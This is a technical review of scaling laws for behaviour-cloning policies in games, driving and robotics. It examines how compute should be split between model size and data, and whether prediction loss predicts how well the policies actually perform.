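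The team trained each model size once and tracked its loss throughout. By C = 6ND, every moment in a training run corresponds to an amount of compute, so each size traces a curve of loss against compute. A small model improves early and then flattens, and the curve of a larger one eventually passes below it. At any given budget, the lowest curve belongs to the compute-optimal size. The team fitted power laws to these best points:

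N_optimal ∝ C^a and D_optimal ∝ C^b

N is still the model's size and D the amount of data. The two exponents must add up to 1, because N times D is proportional to C.

This method, the frontier fit, only works if the curves cross. Where they don't, the team fits the formula from the first section, Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, to the training curves and calculates a from it. With the budget fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where a slightly larger model reduces it by as much as the matching cut in data raises it, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. N^α then grows in proportion to D^β, and combining this with C = 6ND gives a = β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and extra compute is split evenly between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

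Both methods assume fresh data. Earlier research on language models found that up to four passes over a dataset work nearly as well as new data, and the Bleeding Edge runs stayed within that limit. VPT made 15 or 30 passes over its videos, so these laws apply to it only loosely.

### Two designs, two splits

Pearce and colleagues tried two kinds of policy. In the first, which resembles VPT, a small network turns each image into a single vector of numbers (an embedding), and the policy predicts each part of the action separately. These models had 3 million to 108 million parameters, and the frontier fit gave a = 0.66 and b = 0.34.

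The second design is closer to Gato. A frozen image encoder turns each picture into 540 tokens, and the action adds 16 more. These models had 2 million to 27 million parameters, not counting the encoder's 150 million. The curves hardly crossed, so the team used the formula, which gave a = 0.32 and b = 0.68. (One figure in the paper prints 0.78 for b, but then the exponents wouldn't add up to 1.)

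With ten times the compute, the first design should therefore use a model 4.6 times larger (10^0.66) and 2.2 times as much data. The second should use a model 2.1 times larger and 4.8 times as much data.

Part of the explanation is that actions give a network little to learn from. In the token design, only 16 of the 556 tokens at each step (about 3%) count towards the loss, compared with 97% when the same kind of network learns to predict the next image. A recorded action also reveals little about the situation, because a player may walk straight ahead to escape an enemy, chase one or reach a checkpoint. A small model therefore needs a very large amount of data before it stops improving.

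The team reproduced this effect with small models trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The exponent for model size was 0.63 when every character counted and 0.50 when only the last of each 16 characters counted. It fell to 0.15 when the models had to predict only which of two arbitrary groups that last character belonged to.

The other part is compute per action. A transformer with a million parameters uses about 2 million operations to choose an action from a single embedding, but about a billion if it has to process 556 tokens first. The token model can therefore compute a much more complicated function with the same number of parameters, and it takes far more data to reach the limit of what it can learn. Parameter count alone is a poor way to compare agents whose designs differ, as Gato's and VPT's do.

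The contrast between the two designs also depends on the fitting method. For the single-embedding models, the formula gives a = 0.47 instead of 0.66. With this method, ten times the compute calls for a single-embedding model 3.0 times larger or a token model 2.1 times larger, so both designs should put more of the extra compute into data than into size. The token models' exponent of 0.32 is also somewhat uncertain. The best token model had 2 million parameters at 10^18 operations and 11 million at 10^19, a much larger increase than 2.1 times. These readings are coarse because there were only four sizes to choose from, but they give reason to doubt the exponent's second decimal place.

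In the fit for the single-embedding design, the lowest loss approaches a floor of 3.56, and ten times the compute roughly halves the remaining distance. That floor includes whatever is unpredictable in human play, and probably also what a policy can't know from one second of video. For the token design, ten times the compute removes only about 7% of the distance to a floor of 0.1. The fitting procedure allowed no lower value, so the data probably didn't determine that floor.

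Pearce and colleagues measured only loss and never had their policies play Bleeding Edge. They argue that loss is a good stand-in for performance when data is plentiful, based on a correlation they computed from another team's results. Their policies were also small. RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as their largest single-embedding model and 2,000 times as many as their largest token model, and it was pretrained on web data.

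The team tested one extrapolation by training a model of 894 million parameters with about ten times more compute than they had used for the fits. Its loss, size and amount of data closely matched the predictions. But this model was trained to predict the next video frames rather than the player's actions, and the laws for behaviour cloning have not yet been tested this way.

### Do the laws hold for play?

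An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023), did test its policies by having them play. The researchers cloned computer programs instead of people. For eight Atari games, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion steps of its play and cloned it with networks of 1,000 to 5 million parameters. They also cloned AutoAscend, a bot with hand-written rules that plays the 1987 dungeon game NetHack.

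*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* compared up to 12 model sizes per Atari game at equal compute. At each compute budget, plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve, with the best size at its lowest point. The study also plotted return against model size, averaging return over 100 rollouts per model on Atari and 1,000 on NetHack. On Atari, the best return followed a power law in compute until it reached the expert's score. It reached that score in every game except Space Invaders, where the largest budget was too small.

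NetHack was harder. The first version of the study used LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. The team extrapolated from 14 model sizes to estimate what would be needed to match the bot's score of 10,000. One fitting method predicted 43 million parameters and 144 billion steps of play, and the other 17 million parameters and 362 billion steps. The model they then trained, with 30 million parameters and 115 billion steps, scored 1.5 times as high as the best earlier neural agent but fell well short of the bot. This wasn't a strict test of the forecasts, because the run used only about half the compute in either one.

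For the final version, the team replaced the LSTMs with transformers that could look back over thousands of steps. The new fits for return gave exponents of 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for data. This time the team tested its forecasts properly. The loss matched its prediction almost exactly, and the returns were slightly higher than predicted.

The best model size depended on whether the goal was low prediction loss or a high score. For 40 billion steps of data, the predicted best size was 138 million parameters for loss but 32 million for return. Choosing the size by loss would therefore give a model about four times larger than the one predicted to be best for a high score.

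The strongest agent scored 7,784 with one fixed character, a human monk. The best earlier agent to learn purely from recordings had scored 4,504. But the recorded games averaged 17,274, and Tuyls and colleagues found that the return levels off well below that. They suspect that the policy lacks information that the bot, AutoAscend, has because it keeps track of what has happened throughout the game. The loss kept falling as the policy's memory grew to 4,096 steps. Adding the character's inventory, which earlier studies had often left out of the observations, also lowered the loss. If missing information is the cause, more parameters won't close the gap.

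These policies copied a fixed program, as Gato mostly did. Human players differ from each other and make mistakes, which is why Pearce and colleagues used human data.

### Larger models on the road

The study with the most models, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of human driving in the cars of Waymo, the self-driving company. The models' input is five seconds of the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images. From this they predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. One of the eight can be the Waymo car itself, so the task includes cloning its driver.

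As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, with error margins of 0.08 and 0.06. The team fitted the two separately, so the exponents don't add up to exactly 1. At equal compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The team suggests this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so it takes a lot of data to cover enough of the rarer situations.

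| Study | What the policy copied | Measure | Model growth for 10 times the compute | Data growth for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, one embedding per image | People playing Bleeding Edge | Loss | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Pearce and colleagues, 540 tokens per image | People playing Bleeding Edge | Loss | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Tuyls and colleagues, final version | A NetHack bot | Return | 3.2 times | 3.1 times |
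| Baniodeh and colleagues | Drivers and other road users | Loss | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |

In every row, a good part of the extra compute goes into data. In Gato's size comparison, all of a fifteenfold increase went into parameters. Under the token design's exponents, the best use of 15 times the compute would be 2.4 times the parameters and 6.3 times the data. Under the single-embedding design's exponents, it would be 6.0 times the parameters and 2.5 times the data.

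VPT came closer to the recommended split. For its 14-fold increase in compute, the single-embedding exponents imply using 5.7 times the parameters and 2.5 times the data. VPT used seven times the parameters and twice as many passes over the same videos. But the exponents come from models much smaller than VPT's largest.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested their models' driving in simulation. They fine-tuned each model briefly to plan only for the Waymo car along a given route, then let it drive for 30 seconds among recorded and simulated road users. Ten times a second, the model proposed 128 trajectories, and the simulator carried out the first step of the one closest to the average. The team tuned a correction for progress for each model, which made them all about equally assertive. A drive counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than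 the human driver had.

Failures became rarer as training compute grew, roughly along a power law that flattens towards a constant. This is strong evidence that scaling up a behaviour cloning policy can improve how it acts as well as how it predicts. The larger models also had more data, though, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Two of the three kinds of failure are also departures from what the human did, so a policy could avoid them just by imitating more closely. The researchers warn that their compute budgets span little more than a factor of 100, which is too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

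Using more compute while driving can partly make up for a smaller model. When the team drew between 8 and 1,024 sample trajectories from each of three models, a smaller model with more samples could compete with a larger one. Beyond a certain point, extra samples helped little and it was better to switch to the larger model.

The study also touches on VPT's idea of learning from other people's recordings. Models trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict the Waymo car's movements, and ten miles of this data were as useful as two to three miles of the car's own driving. The same Waymo cars recorded all the observations, though, so data from elsewhere may be less useful.

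### What if data is limited?

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue and colleagues studied scaling with a limited set of recordings, which is all most teams have. They used about 7,000 hours of people playing roughly 40 video games. They trained four sizes of model, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters (about the size of the full Gato), on each of five amounts of data, from 6% of the recordings to all of them. Each model made repeated passes over its data until it stopped improving.

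Larger models generally had lower loss on held-out play, and the advantage was clearest with half or all of the data. The team fitted a formula to the amount of data but not to model size. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank as D^−0.23, where D is the amount of data. Halving that gap takes about 19 times as much play, so a dataset of 7,000 hours would have to grow to more than 130,000.

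The models also played two simple test games the team had built. In one, the model drives a hovercraft around a track. In the other, it fights an enemy in a small arena.

| | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 10 | 20 | 9 | 22 |
| Hovercraft lap, in seconds (lower is better) | 42 | 37 | 44 | 37 |
| Shooting game, hits scored minus hits taken | 24 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Images processed per second | 80 | 64 | 62 | 40 |

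The largest model shot best and tied for the fastest lap, but performance didn't rise steadily with size. The 600M model drove slowest, and comparing only the 150M and 300M models would have made the smaller one look better at shooting. Each score averages only three runs, so some of this unevenness is probably noise.

For commercial games such as DOOM and Quake, team members watched pairs of videos without knowing which model had played, and judged which looked more human and made better progress. They preferred the 1.2B model. For each task they had picked the best of three runs, which favours a model that sometimes plays very well over one that is consistently decent.

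The team then pretrained the 600M model as in VPT, on about ten times as much web video with inferred actions, before training it on the real recordings. Its loss fell substantially, but the judges didn't clearly prefer its play. Its lap time improved from 44 to 38 seconds, while its shooting score dropped from 28 to 24. Yue and colleagues suspect that unrelated videos taught it movements that look out of place in a particular game.

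Speed requirements limited the size of these models, as they had limited Gato's. The policy has to act 20 times a second on a consumer graphics card, and with 1.2 billion parameters it could act at most 40 times a second.

### Can size cure causal confusion?

A cloned policy can predict actions well for the wrong reason, a problem called causal confusion. Suppose a car's recordings include the brake light on its dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver has just braked, and braking usually lasts a while, so a policy can predict braking accurately by watching the light and ignoring the road. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. In video games, a policy with this problem often repeats the previous action, which is nearly always a good guess at 20 actions a second.

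Yue and colleagues first built a toy version of the braking problem. The policy sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on, and three inputs of random noise. It should brake for obstacles and ignore everything else. Even a linear model, the simplest kind of network, can represent this, but it made no progress towards learning the rule with standard training. Networks with more layers learned it, and deeper ones learned it faster. Since the linear model had enough capacity, depth must have helped with the learning itself.

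The team needed a different test for the large game-playing models. They replaced some of the images in a recording with images from another scene in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's action probabilities shifted. If a policy merely repeats its last action, these probabilities would hardly shift. The shift grew with both model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

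The test shows that images influence larger models more, but a model could react strongly to irrelevant visual details and still score well. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, so it isn't a simple measure of policy quality. It is also hard to attribute the result to depth, since the 600M model has fewer than half as many layers as the 300M model. Still, the finding plausibly explains why scale might improve behaviour by more than the drop in loss suggests. The confusion was clearest with little data, and it shrank as the dataset grew and after the team changed how the network produces its actions.

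### Can many small studies add up to a law?

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, analysed small published comparisons of scale instead of training models. They reviewed 327 papers on large models for robots and found that only 13% included any such comparison. They fitted a separate power law to each comparison that had at least three points and reported a success rate. They conclude that robots improve predictably with more data, parameters and compute, and do so faster than language models.

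There is little evidence on model size. The survey found 125 size comparisons in 22 papers, but only 43 of them, from 11 papers, included at least three sizes. Many of those 11 papers contributed several tasks each. A comparison with exactly three sizes still can't test the fitted formula, which has three unknowns.

The comparison with language models is also doubtful. The published exponents for language describe prediction loss, while those for robots describe success rates, which can't exceed 100% and depend on how hard the tests are. The survey includes language models that plan for robots as well as policies that control them, so it isn't only about behaviour cloning. If robotics teams tend to publish the comparisons in which scale helped, the survey's results are biased in the same direction. Some of its data come from the Gato paper, so it can't independently confirm Gato's results.

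## Does a lower prediction error mean better behaviour?

Pearce and colleagues and the Waymo team both fitted their scaling laws to prediction loss, which measures how well a model predicts recorded actions. These laws are evidence about how well larger agents act only if a policy that predicts better also acts better. This is largely true when a policy copies one skilled program from fresh data and then acts in the same environment. It is less reliably true with human or human-like demonstrations, and in some experiments loss fell while behaviour got worse.

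Researchers would like to rely on loss because they can check it at any point in training, whereas measuring success takes many rollouts per model. Some models also can't act sensibly without fine-tuning.

A policy with lower loss can perform worse, because loss averages over every recorded step, while success may depend on only a few. Suppose a robot arm must close its gripper at the right moment in a task of 500 steps. Policy A gives the correct action at this critical step a probability of 0.9 and has a loss of 0.100 at each of the other 499 steps, for a total loss of 50.0. Policy B has a slightly lower loss of 0.098 at each of the other steps, but gives the correct action at the critical step a probability of only 0.45. Its total loss is lower, at 49.7, but it grasps the object half as often.

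### Four games where loss tracked the score

Pearce and colleagues didn't have their own policies play Bleeding Edge. Their case for judging policies by loss rests on models that Tuyls and colleagues trained to copy programs playing Atari and NetHack. Tuyls and colleagues could test many models because these games run quickly and the copied programs were skilled enough that the clones needed no fine-tuning.

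Pearce and colleagues read pairs of loss and return from the plots in Tuyls and colleagues' study and calculated the correlation between them, where −1 would mean that all the points lay on one falling straight line. It was −0.97 for NetHack, −0.96 for Bank Heist, −0.94 for Breakout and −0.98 for Space Invaders. Tuyls and colleagues found a strong relationship in all nine games they studied, including these four. As the loss of the best model at each compute budget fell, its return rose smoothly.

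Earlier researchers had reported only weak correlations between validation loss (loss on held-out recordings) and performance. Pearce and colleagues attributed the weak correlations to small datasets. A model that trains repeatedly on the same recordings starts to overfit, which raises its validation loss but may slightly improve how it acts. If it sees each example only once, it can't overfit in this way, and training loss and validation loss become equivalent.

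The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The models in the four games ranged from roughly a thousand parameters to a hundred million or more. The tiny models predict and play badly, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. Using loss to choose between two good models is harder. In the final NetHack experiments, the model size predicted to give the lowest loss was about four times the size predicted to give the highest score.

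The demonstrators were also unusually simple to learn from. Each game had one fixed program as its demonstrator, so a lower loss meant a closer copy of a single player with a known score. In recordings of many people, a model can also lower its loss by predicting weak players better. Tuyls and colleagues left human NetHack recordings for later work, partly because those recordings lack the players' actions. They also chose games that award points fairly steadily, and they warn that scores in general may not improve smoothly with scale. Such games leave out rare successes like making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which VPT never did by behaviour cloning alone.

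### Which loss predicted VPT's play?

The Gato team found that loss on held-out data predicted returns poorly. Baker and colleagues later found something similar with VPT, whose largest model had the lowest loss on web video but crafted the least in zero-shot tests.

Loss on the contractors' recordings, which came from the same game engine as the tests, did rank the three model sizes in order of their test performance. So did loss on held-out house-building recordings after the models were fine-tuned on that task.

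The contractor loss, measured on recordings that matched the test environment, was a good way to choose between VPT's models but a bad way to decide when to stop training one. For the 0.5B model, it started to rise after 7 of the 30 passes over the data, which would normally be a reason to stop. But the model's zero-shot play held steady after that, and its play after fine-tuning kept improving.

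### Robot demonstrations built to look human

VPT's results could come from the visual mismatch between web video and the game. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed such mismatches by generating all the data themselves. Their benchmark, OCBench, has 28 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as stacking blocks, locking drawers and solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A script produces the demonstrations at up to 200,000 steps a second on one graphics card.

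Unlike people, older scripts often push the robot to the limits of its range or add random noise to vary its movements. Park and Levine's script picks random waypoints for each phase of a task, such as grasping and lifting, and joins them with a smooth curve. It varies the grip, speed and overall strategy, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. Its actions are statistically closer to human demonstrations, though Park and Levine acknowledge that it doesn't mimic people perfectly.

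Park and Levine's policies receive the exact positions of the objects and joints instead of images. They output 25 actions at a time, which the arm carries out over half a second before the policy receives new positions. Most of the policies were trained by flow matching, a common method for robot policies in which a network learns to turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. The loss measures the error in those corrections, not in the finished action.

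On a task with two blocks and another with a drawer and a window, validation loss fell and then kept rising, while the success rate generally held steady or improved. The policies at the end of training did substantially better than those at the point of lowest validation loss, where textbooks recommend stopping.

More data could also make policies worse. Policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations of a one-block task did worse than policies trained on 10,000, as did policies trained on 30,000 demonstrations of the drawer task rather than 10,000. The differences were small but statistically significant, with four separately generated datasets for each condition. Researchers in driving and robotics had seen this before and suspected that their larger datasets contained a different mix of behaviour. That can't be the reason here, because the same script produced the smaller and larger datasets.

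Park and Levine tested two explanations and found neither sufficient:

- **The loss measures the wrong thing.** The squared error of the finished action did track success better than the flow loss. But success kept climbing after 200,000 training steps, when this error had levelled off, and the error didn't fully explain why more data hurt.
- **The network is too small for the larger dataset.** They trained models four times as large, with 540 million parameters, and the larger dataset still did worse.

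They favour a third idea but haven't tested it directly. An overfitted policy may stick close to the most similar demonstration it remembers, which keeps the robot in familiar situations and limits compounding error.

### Fresh data doesn't always help

These results are compatible with Pearce and colleagues' argument, since the policies trained repeatedly on fixed datasets. But when Park and Levine trained policies on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, a lower loss still didn't guarantee better behaviour.

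One of these experiments compared a policy that received only the current observation with one that also received the last half-second of observations. The policy with the history had lower flow loss and action error but did worse at the task. The cause may be causal confusion, or a policy with more inputs may have more ways to end up in an unfamiliar situation.

In another experiment, Park and Levine changed only the scale of the input numbers, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10 or 0.1. Every version contained the same information, and the training and validation errors were almost identical, but the success rates differed substantially. They then ran the policies and measured how far each action was from the one the script would have taken in the same state. This error tracked success better than the error on recorded states did. It is close to the ε in the theory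 of compounding error. Measuring it, like running DAgger, requires an expert that can supply an action in any state, so it can rarely be measured outside simulation.

By default, Park and Levine replaced the 25,000 demonstrations in their stream every 100,000 training steps, so on the one-block task the policy used each example at least three times on average. This is more repetition than in the single-pass training that Pearce and colleagues have in mind, but far less than in most robot training, and Park and Levine rule out overfitting as the cause.

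Some failures came from the format of the actions. Policies that chose one action at a time, 50 times a second, failed almost completely on two tasks despite the fresh data, while those that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. Compounding error may explain part of this difference, since a policy that decides more often has more chances to go wrong. It can't explain all of it, because a policy that decided at every step, using an observation up to nine steps old, also performed strongly. Another possible explanation is that the demonstrator follows a plan that the current positions don't reveal. When the scripted demonstrator made a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close.

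RT-2 also chooses one action at a time, but its largest version chooses at most three a second. Each of its actions therefore lasts almost as long as one of these 25-action chunks, so the problem may not apply to it in the same way.

### Do human demonstrations need larger networks?

On older benchmarks with scripted or machine-learned demonstrators, small networks are enough. Park and Levine found that a network with eight layers of 256 units, roughly half a million parameters, reached the best performance on simple tasks with one or two blocks. On two OCBench tasks, success kept improving up to about 500 million parameters, a thousand times as many, even though the policies had no images to interpret.

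They wondered whether flow matching was responsible, since it may need more capacity than other methods. To test this, they trained policies that turn each chunk of actions into a few discrete tokens and predict those tokens in order, as a language model does. Small networks did better with this method than with flow matching, but success still rose with network size.

This is good evidence that size can improve behaviour, and not only prediction. It also suggests that the source of the demonstrations affects how much difference a size comparison will show. The 79M specialist that nearly solved Meta-World had copied trained programs, and it might have fallen further short with human demonstrations of the same tasks. But machine-made data isn't always easy to copy, and models of tens of millions of parameters did better than smaller ones at copying NetHack's rule-based bot. Whether a person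 produced the behaviour probably matters less than how varied it is and how much it depends on things the policy can't see.

### Similar loss, worse annotation

In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, Chandok and Park (2026) found a case where the largest model did clearly worse. They simulated nine tasks of the kind scientists do in annotation software, such as tracking animals in video or tracing neurons through microscope images. Their virtual annotators explore the data, place markers, and sometimes make mistakes and undo them. On one task, the virtual annotator's mix of actions was broadly similar to that of three people. The policies see screenshots and predict where to click next.

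Models of four sizes trained on all nine tasks and then operated the software by themselves. The average score peaked at 46.3% with 95 million parameters and fell to 36.1% with 320 million. The four loss curves almost overlapped when plotted against compute, so models with similar losses differed by about 10 points in average score.

| Parameters | Training steps | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
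| 25 million | 380,000 | 12.2 million |
| 28 million | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 95 million | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 320 million | 30,000 | 0.96 million |

Chandok and Park conclude that, at these sizes, adding parameters has little advantage over training a smaller model for longer. They also suggest that the largest model may have overfitted to predicting the type of the next action, making its clicks less precise. The share of markers landing within 5 pixels of the target fell from 63.5% with 28 million parameters to 49.8% with 320 million.

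Overfitting seems unlikely, because the dataset held 21.8 million examples and the largest model trained on fewer than one in twenty of them. The team gave every size the same compute, so the 320M model trained on less than a third as many examples as the 95M model. In a separate run on a single task, precise clicking appeared only after the loss had dropped a long way. The simplest explanation is that training ended before the largest model learned this skill. The result is therefore weak evidence that size itself does harm, and better evidence that there is a best model size for a given amount of compute.

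A comparison at equal loss is harder to explain this way. The smaller models were slightly better at decisions such as when to undo a mistake or finish the task, while marker placement didn't depend on size. Chandok and Park guess that a small network has to learn general rules, while a large one can memorise surface patterns. Equal loss didn't mean equal skill at these rare decisions, as with the gripper in the earlier example.

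Their fine-tuning experiments only partly support Park and Levine's finding that overfitting is harmless. On a new task with 500 recordings, doubling the training from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 64.8%. But when they fine-tuned a model to trace neurons in real images of a worm's nervous system, validation loss was lowest at step 27,000, while the tracing was most accurate at step 56,000. Overfitting can evidently be harmful or harmless, so a team can't use a rising validation loss alone to decide whether to stop training.

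### Which offline measure tracks a real robot?

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026, *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*) compared several measures with the success of physical robots. Park and Levine cite the study as an example of policies that improve as they overfit. Allshire and colleagues released about 3,500 hours of human demonstrations on a two-armed robot, but they trained the policies for this comparison on a private set of 7,000 hours. The robots threw bottles into a bin, loaded plates into a rack and turned mugs the right way up. Each policy attempted each task 50 times.

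| Offline measure | What it captures | Relation to real-world success |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Flow error on the demonstrations used for training | Lower loss went with higher success |
| Validation loss | The same error on held-out demonstrations | No significant correlation |
| Validation action error | Distance between the policy's finished actions and the recorded ones, on held-out demonstrations | Strongest correlation |

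The pattern held across two kinds of policy and several batch sizes. In one run, validation loss fell and then rose while the robot kept improving. Training repeatedly on the same data can explain only part of this. If the private recordings were made at 30 frames a second, like the released ones, the longest training runs made only about two and a half passes over them. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the policies saw far fewer distinct situations than frames.

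Training loss and success both tend to improve during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if loss were a poor way to compare finished models. Allshire and colleagues say that the offline measures helped them with small design decisions but couldn't reliably predict success rates. Simulated rollouts predicted them better. Across 12 saved versions of their policies, success in simulation had a correlation of 0.85 with success on the real robots, and the share of each task completed had a correlation of 0.91.

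The paper trained four versions of one policy, from 153 million to 1.93 billion parameters, and compared them by training loss. The larger versions reached a lower loss at equal steps and at equal compute. The paper doesn't report how the smaller versions performed on a robot, and it lists scaling laws for behaviour cloning among its open questions.

### When can loss stand in for behaviour?

Loss is a more reliable guide to behaviour when it is measured on fresh data, but the policies being compared must also be similar. In Park and Levine's study, loss on fresh data failed most clearly to predict behaviour when the policies had different inputs. Pearce and colleagues changed only the size of the network within each of their two designs, and they fitted their laws to training loss. Training loss did track success on Allshire and colleagues' robots, which learned from people, so loss can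 be useful with human demonstrations. The annotation study shows that even models of the same design can have similar losses and quite different scores, at least when they have trained on different amounts of data.

Based on the Bleeding Edge laws, a larger compute budget, well divided between model size and data, should therefore probably produce a policy that plays better. The laws' estimates of the best model size are less certain. In NetHack, Tuyls and colleagues found that the exponent for model size was 0.61 for loss and 0.51 for return, though the margins of error overlap. The Waymo laws have extra support from the team's driving simulations.

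Loss is least reliable as a measure of behaviour in VPT, which made many passes over the same videos and tested in an environment that may have looked different from them. A team in the same position would do better to choose between model sizes by comparing their loss on a small set of recordings from the test environment, but would still need rollouts to decide when to stop training.

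## Have larger backbones made robot policies better since RT-2?

Larger backbones have sometimes made robot policies better since RT-2, but not consistently. In 2024 a 7B policy beat a 55B one, and in 2026 comparisons, performance did not improve steadily between about 2B and 32B. A 552B backbone helped in a November 2026 study, most clearly when demonstrations were scarce or the test scenes had changed.

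### RT-2-X and the same two sizes

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 robotics laboratories, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. It retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine types of robot arm to produce RT-1-X, with 35 million parameters, and RT-2-X, with 55 billion.

RT-1-X beat the laboratories' own policies on four of five small datasets, so even a small network could benefit from other robots' data. It did worse where one robot already had plenty of data. On RT-1's kitchen tasks, the original RT-1 succeeded in 92% of attempts, while RT-1-X, with the same design, succeeded in 73%. The larger RT-2-X succeeded in 91%. The team concluded that RT-1-X was too small to absorb such varied data.

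That is a reasonable explanation for the drop, though kitchen data also made up a smaller share of RT-1-X's training. RT-2-X differs from RT-1-X in web pre-training and design as well as size. RT-2-X beat the original RT-1 in only one of the three evaluations on large datasets, by 50% to 40%, and performed about the same in the other two.

The team then repeated RT-2's comparison of 5B and 55B models. One test used RT-2's unseen objects, backgrounds and environments. The other used skills that were missing from the Google robot's own recordings but present in another robot's. The numbers are success rates in percent.

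| Policy | Receives past images | Skills from another robot | Unseen objects, backgrounds and environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55B | No | 76 | 61 |
| 5B | No | 15 | 30 |
| 5B | Yes | 44 | 52 |
| 5B, no web pre-training | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The paper's text compares the 55B model with the 5B model that had past images. It is fairer to compare the two models without past images, where the 55B model leads by 61 points on skills and 31 on unseen conditions, compared with 19 points in RT-2's ablation. But adding a short image history raised the 5B model's score on unseen conditions by 22 points. The paper doesn't report a 55B model with the same history, so the table can't show whether the gap would remain if both models had it.

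### Why did a 7B policy beat a 55B one?

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a 7B policy that anyone can download. It divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins, as RT-2 does. Its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X's across 29 tasks on two robots, with 230 rollouts per policy. The two policies performed about equally on the Google robot, so the advantage came from the other robot, a small arm called WidowX.

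OpenVLA had several advantages unrelated to model size. It learned from 970,000 demonstrations, while RT-2-X had 350,000. Its developers cleaned the data more carefully, for example by removing steps in which the recorded action was all zeros. Its image encoder also combines two pre-trained networks, one of which is better at spatial detail. RT-2-X still did better on tasks involving objects and concepts from the web that the robot data lacked. OpenVLA's developers attributed this to RT-2-X's larger-scale web pre-training and to its continued training on web data alongside robot data.

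On these tests, OpenVLA's other changes together outweighed an eightfold difference in parameters, so its result doesn't show that 7B is a better size than 55B.

The developers also tried three backbones before choosing one. LLaVA beat IDEFICS-1 by 35 points on tasks where the robot had to pick the right object out of several, and Prismatic added about 10 points more. They didn't vary size within one family, and listed the effect of backbone size among their open questions. The 7B model never learned to predict the actions in DROID, an especially varied dataset, very accurately, and the team thought doing so might take a larger model or a larger share of DROID data.

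### How control speed limits size

RT-2-X ran in the cloud, as RT-2 had. OpenVLA could run on a single consumer graphics card, but only at about six actions a second.

OpenVLA reports evidence that running slowly makes a policy less successful, from tests of the model compressed to save memory. At 8 bits per parameter, it produced only 1.2 actions a second on the test hardware, and its success rate was 58%, down from 71% without compression. At 4 bits, it ran at 3 actions a second and succeeded 72% of the time. The two compressed versions predicted recorded actions about equally well, so the paper attributes the 8-bit version's drop to its speed. With 80 rollouts each, the gap between the two versions is only about two standard errors, but this is one of the few comparisons in which speed changed while the policy stayed nearly the same.

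*π0* (2024) describes a design that is better suited to fast control. A vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a separate, smaller network called an action expert produces a chunk of continuous movements by flow matching. The backbone has about 3 billion parameters and the expert about 300 million. Many later teams also chose small backbones. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists backbones from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, most between 2 and 4 billion.

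Even these are slow on the computers that robots carry. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), from the chip company Huixi, measured π0's successor, π0.5, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer. Each call took 858 milliseconds, including 528 for the backbone and 257 for the action expert. Huixi's target was 100 milliseconds, or ten calls a second.

A backbone's computation grows with the number of input tokens as well as its parameter count, so two policies of the same size can run at very different speeds. π0.5's backbone turns each image into 256 tokens, while the one Huixi chose, a 2.1B version of Qwen3-VL, uses 64. With that backbone and the company's own chip, Huixi's policy ran 11.7 times a second.

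### Controlled comparisons in 2026

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, attached the same simple action head to nine backbones with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters. The head adds less than 1% to the parameter count. They trained all the weights on robot data and tested the policies in three simulators. CALVIN measures how many of five consecutive instructions a policy completes in an unfamiliar scene. SimplerEnv takes policies trained on real recordings and tests them in simulated copies of the same setups. LIBERO-Long has ten multi-step tabletop tasks. This table shows the smallest backbone and the whole Qwen3-VL family.

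| Backbone | Parameters | CALVIN (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7B | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.1B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4.4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.1B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

The 2.1B Qwen3-VL scored highest of the nine backbones on CALVIN and LIBERO-Long. On SimplerEnv, success rose with size up to 8.8B and then fell. KosMos-2, the smallest backbone, had the highest score on SimplerEnv and the lowest on CALVIN.

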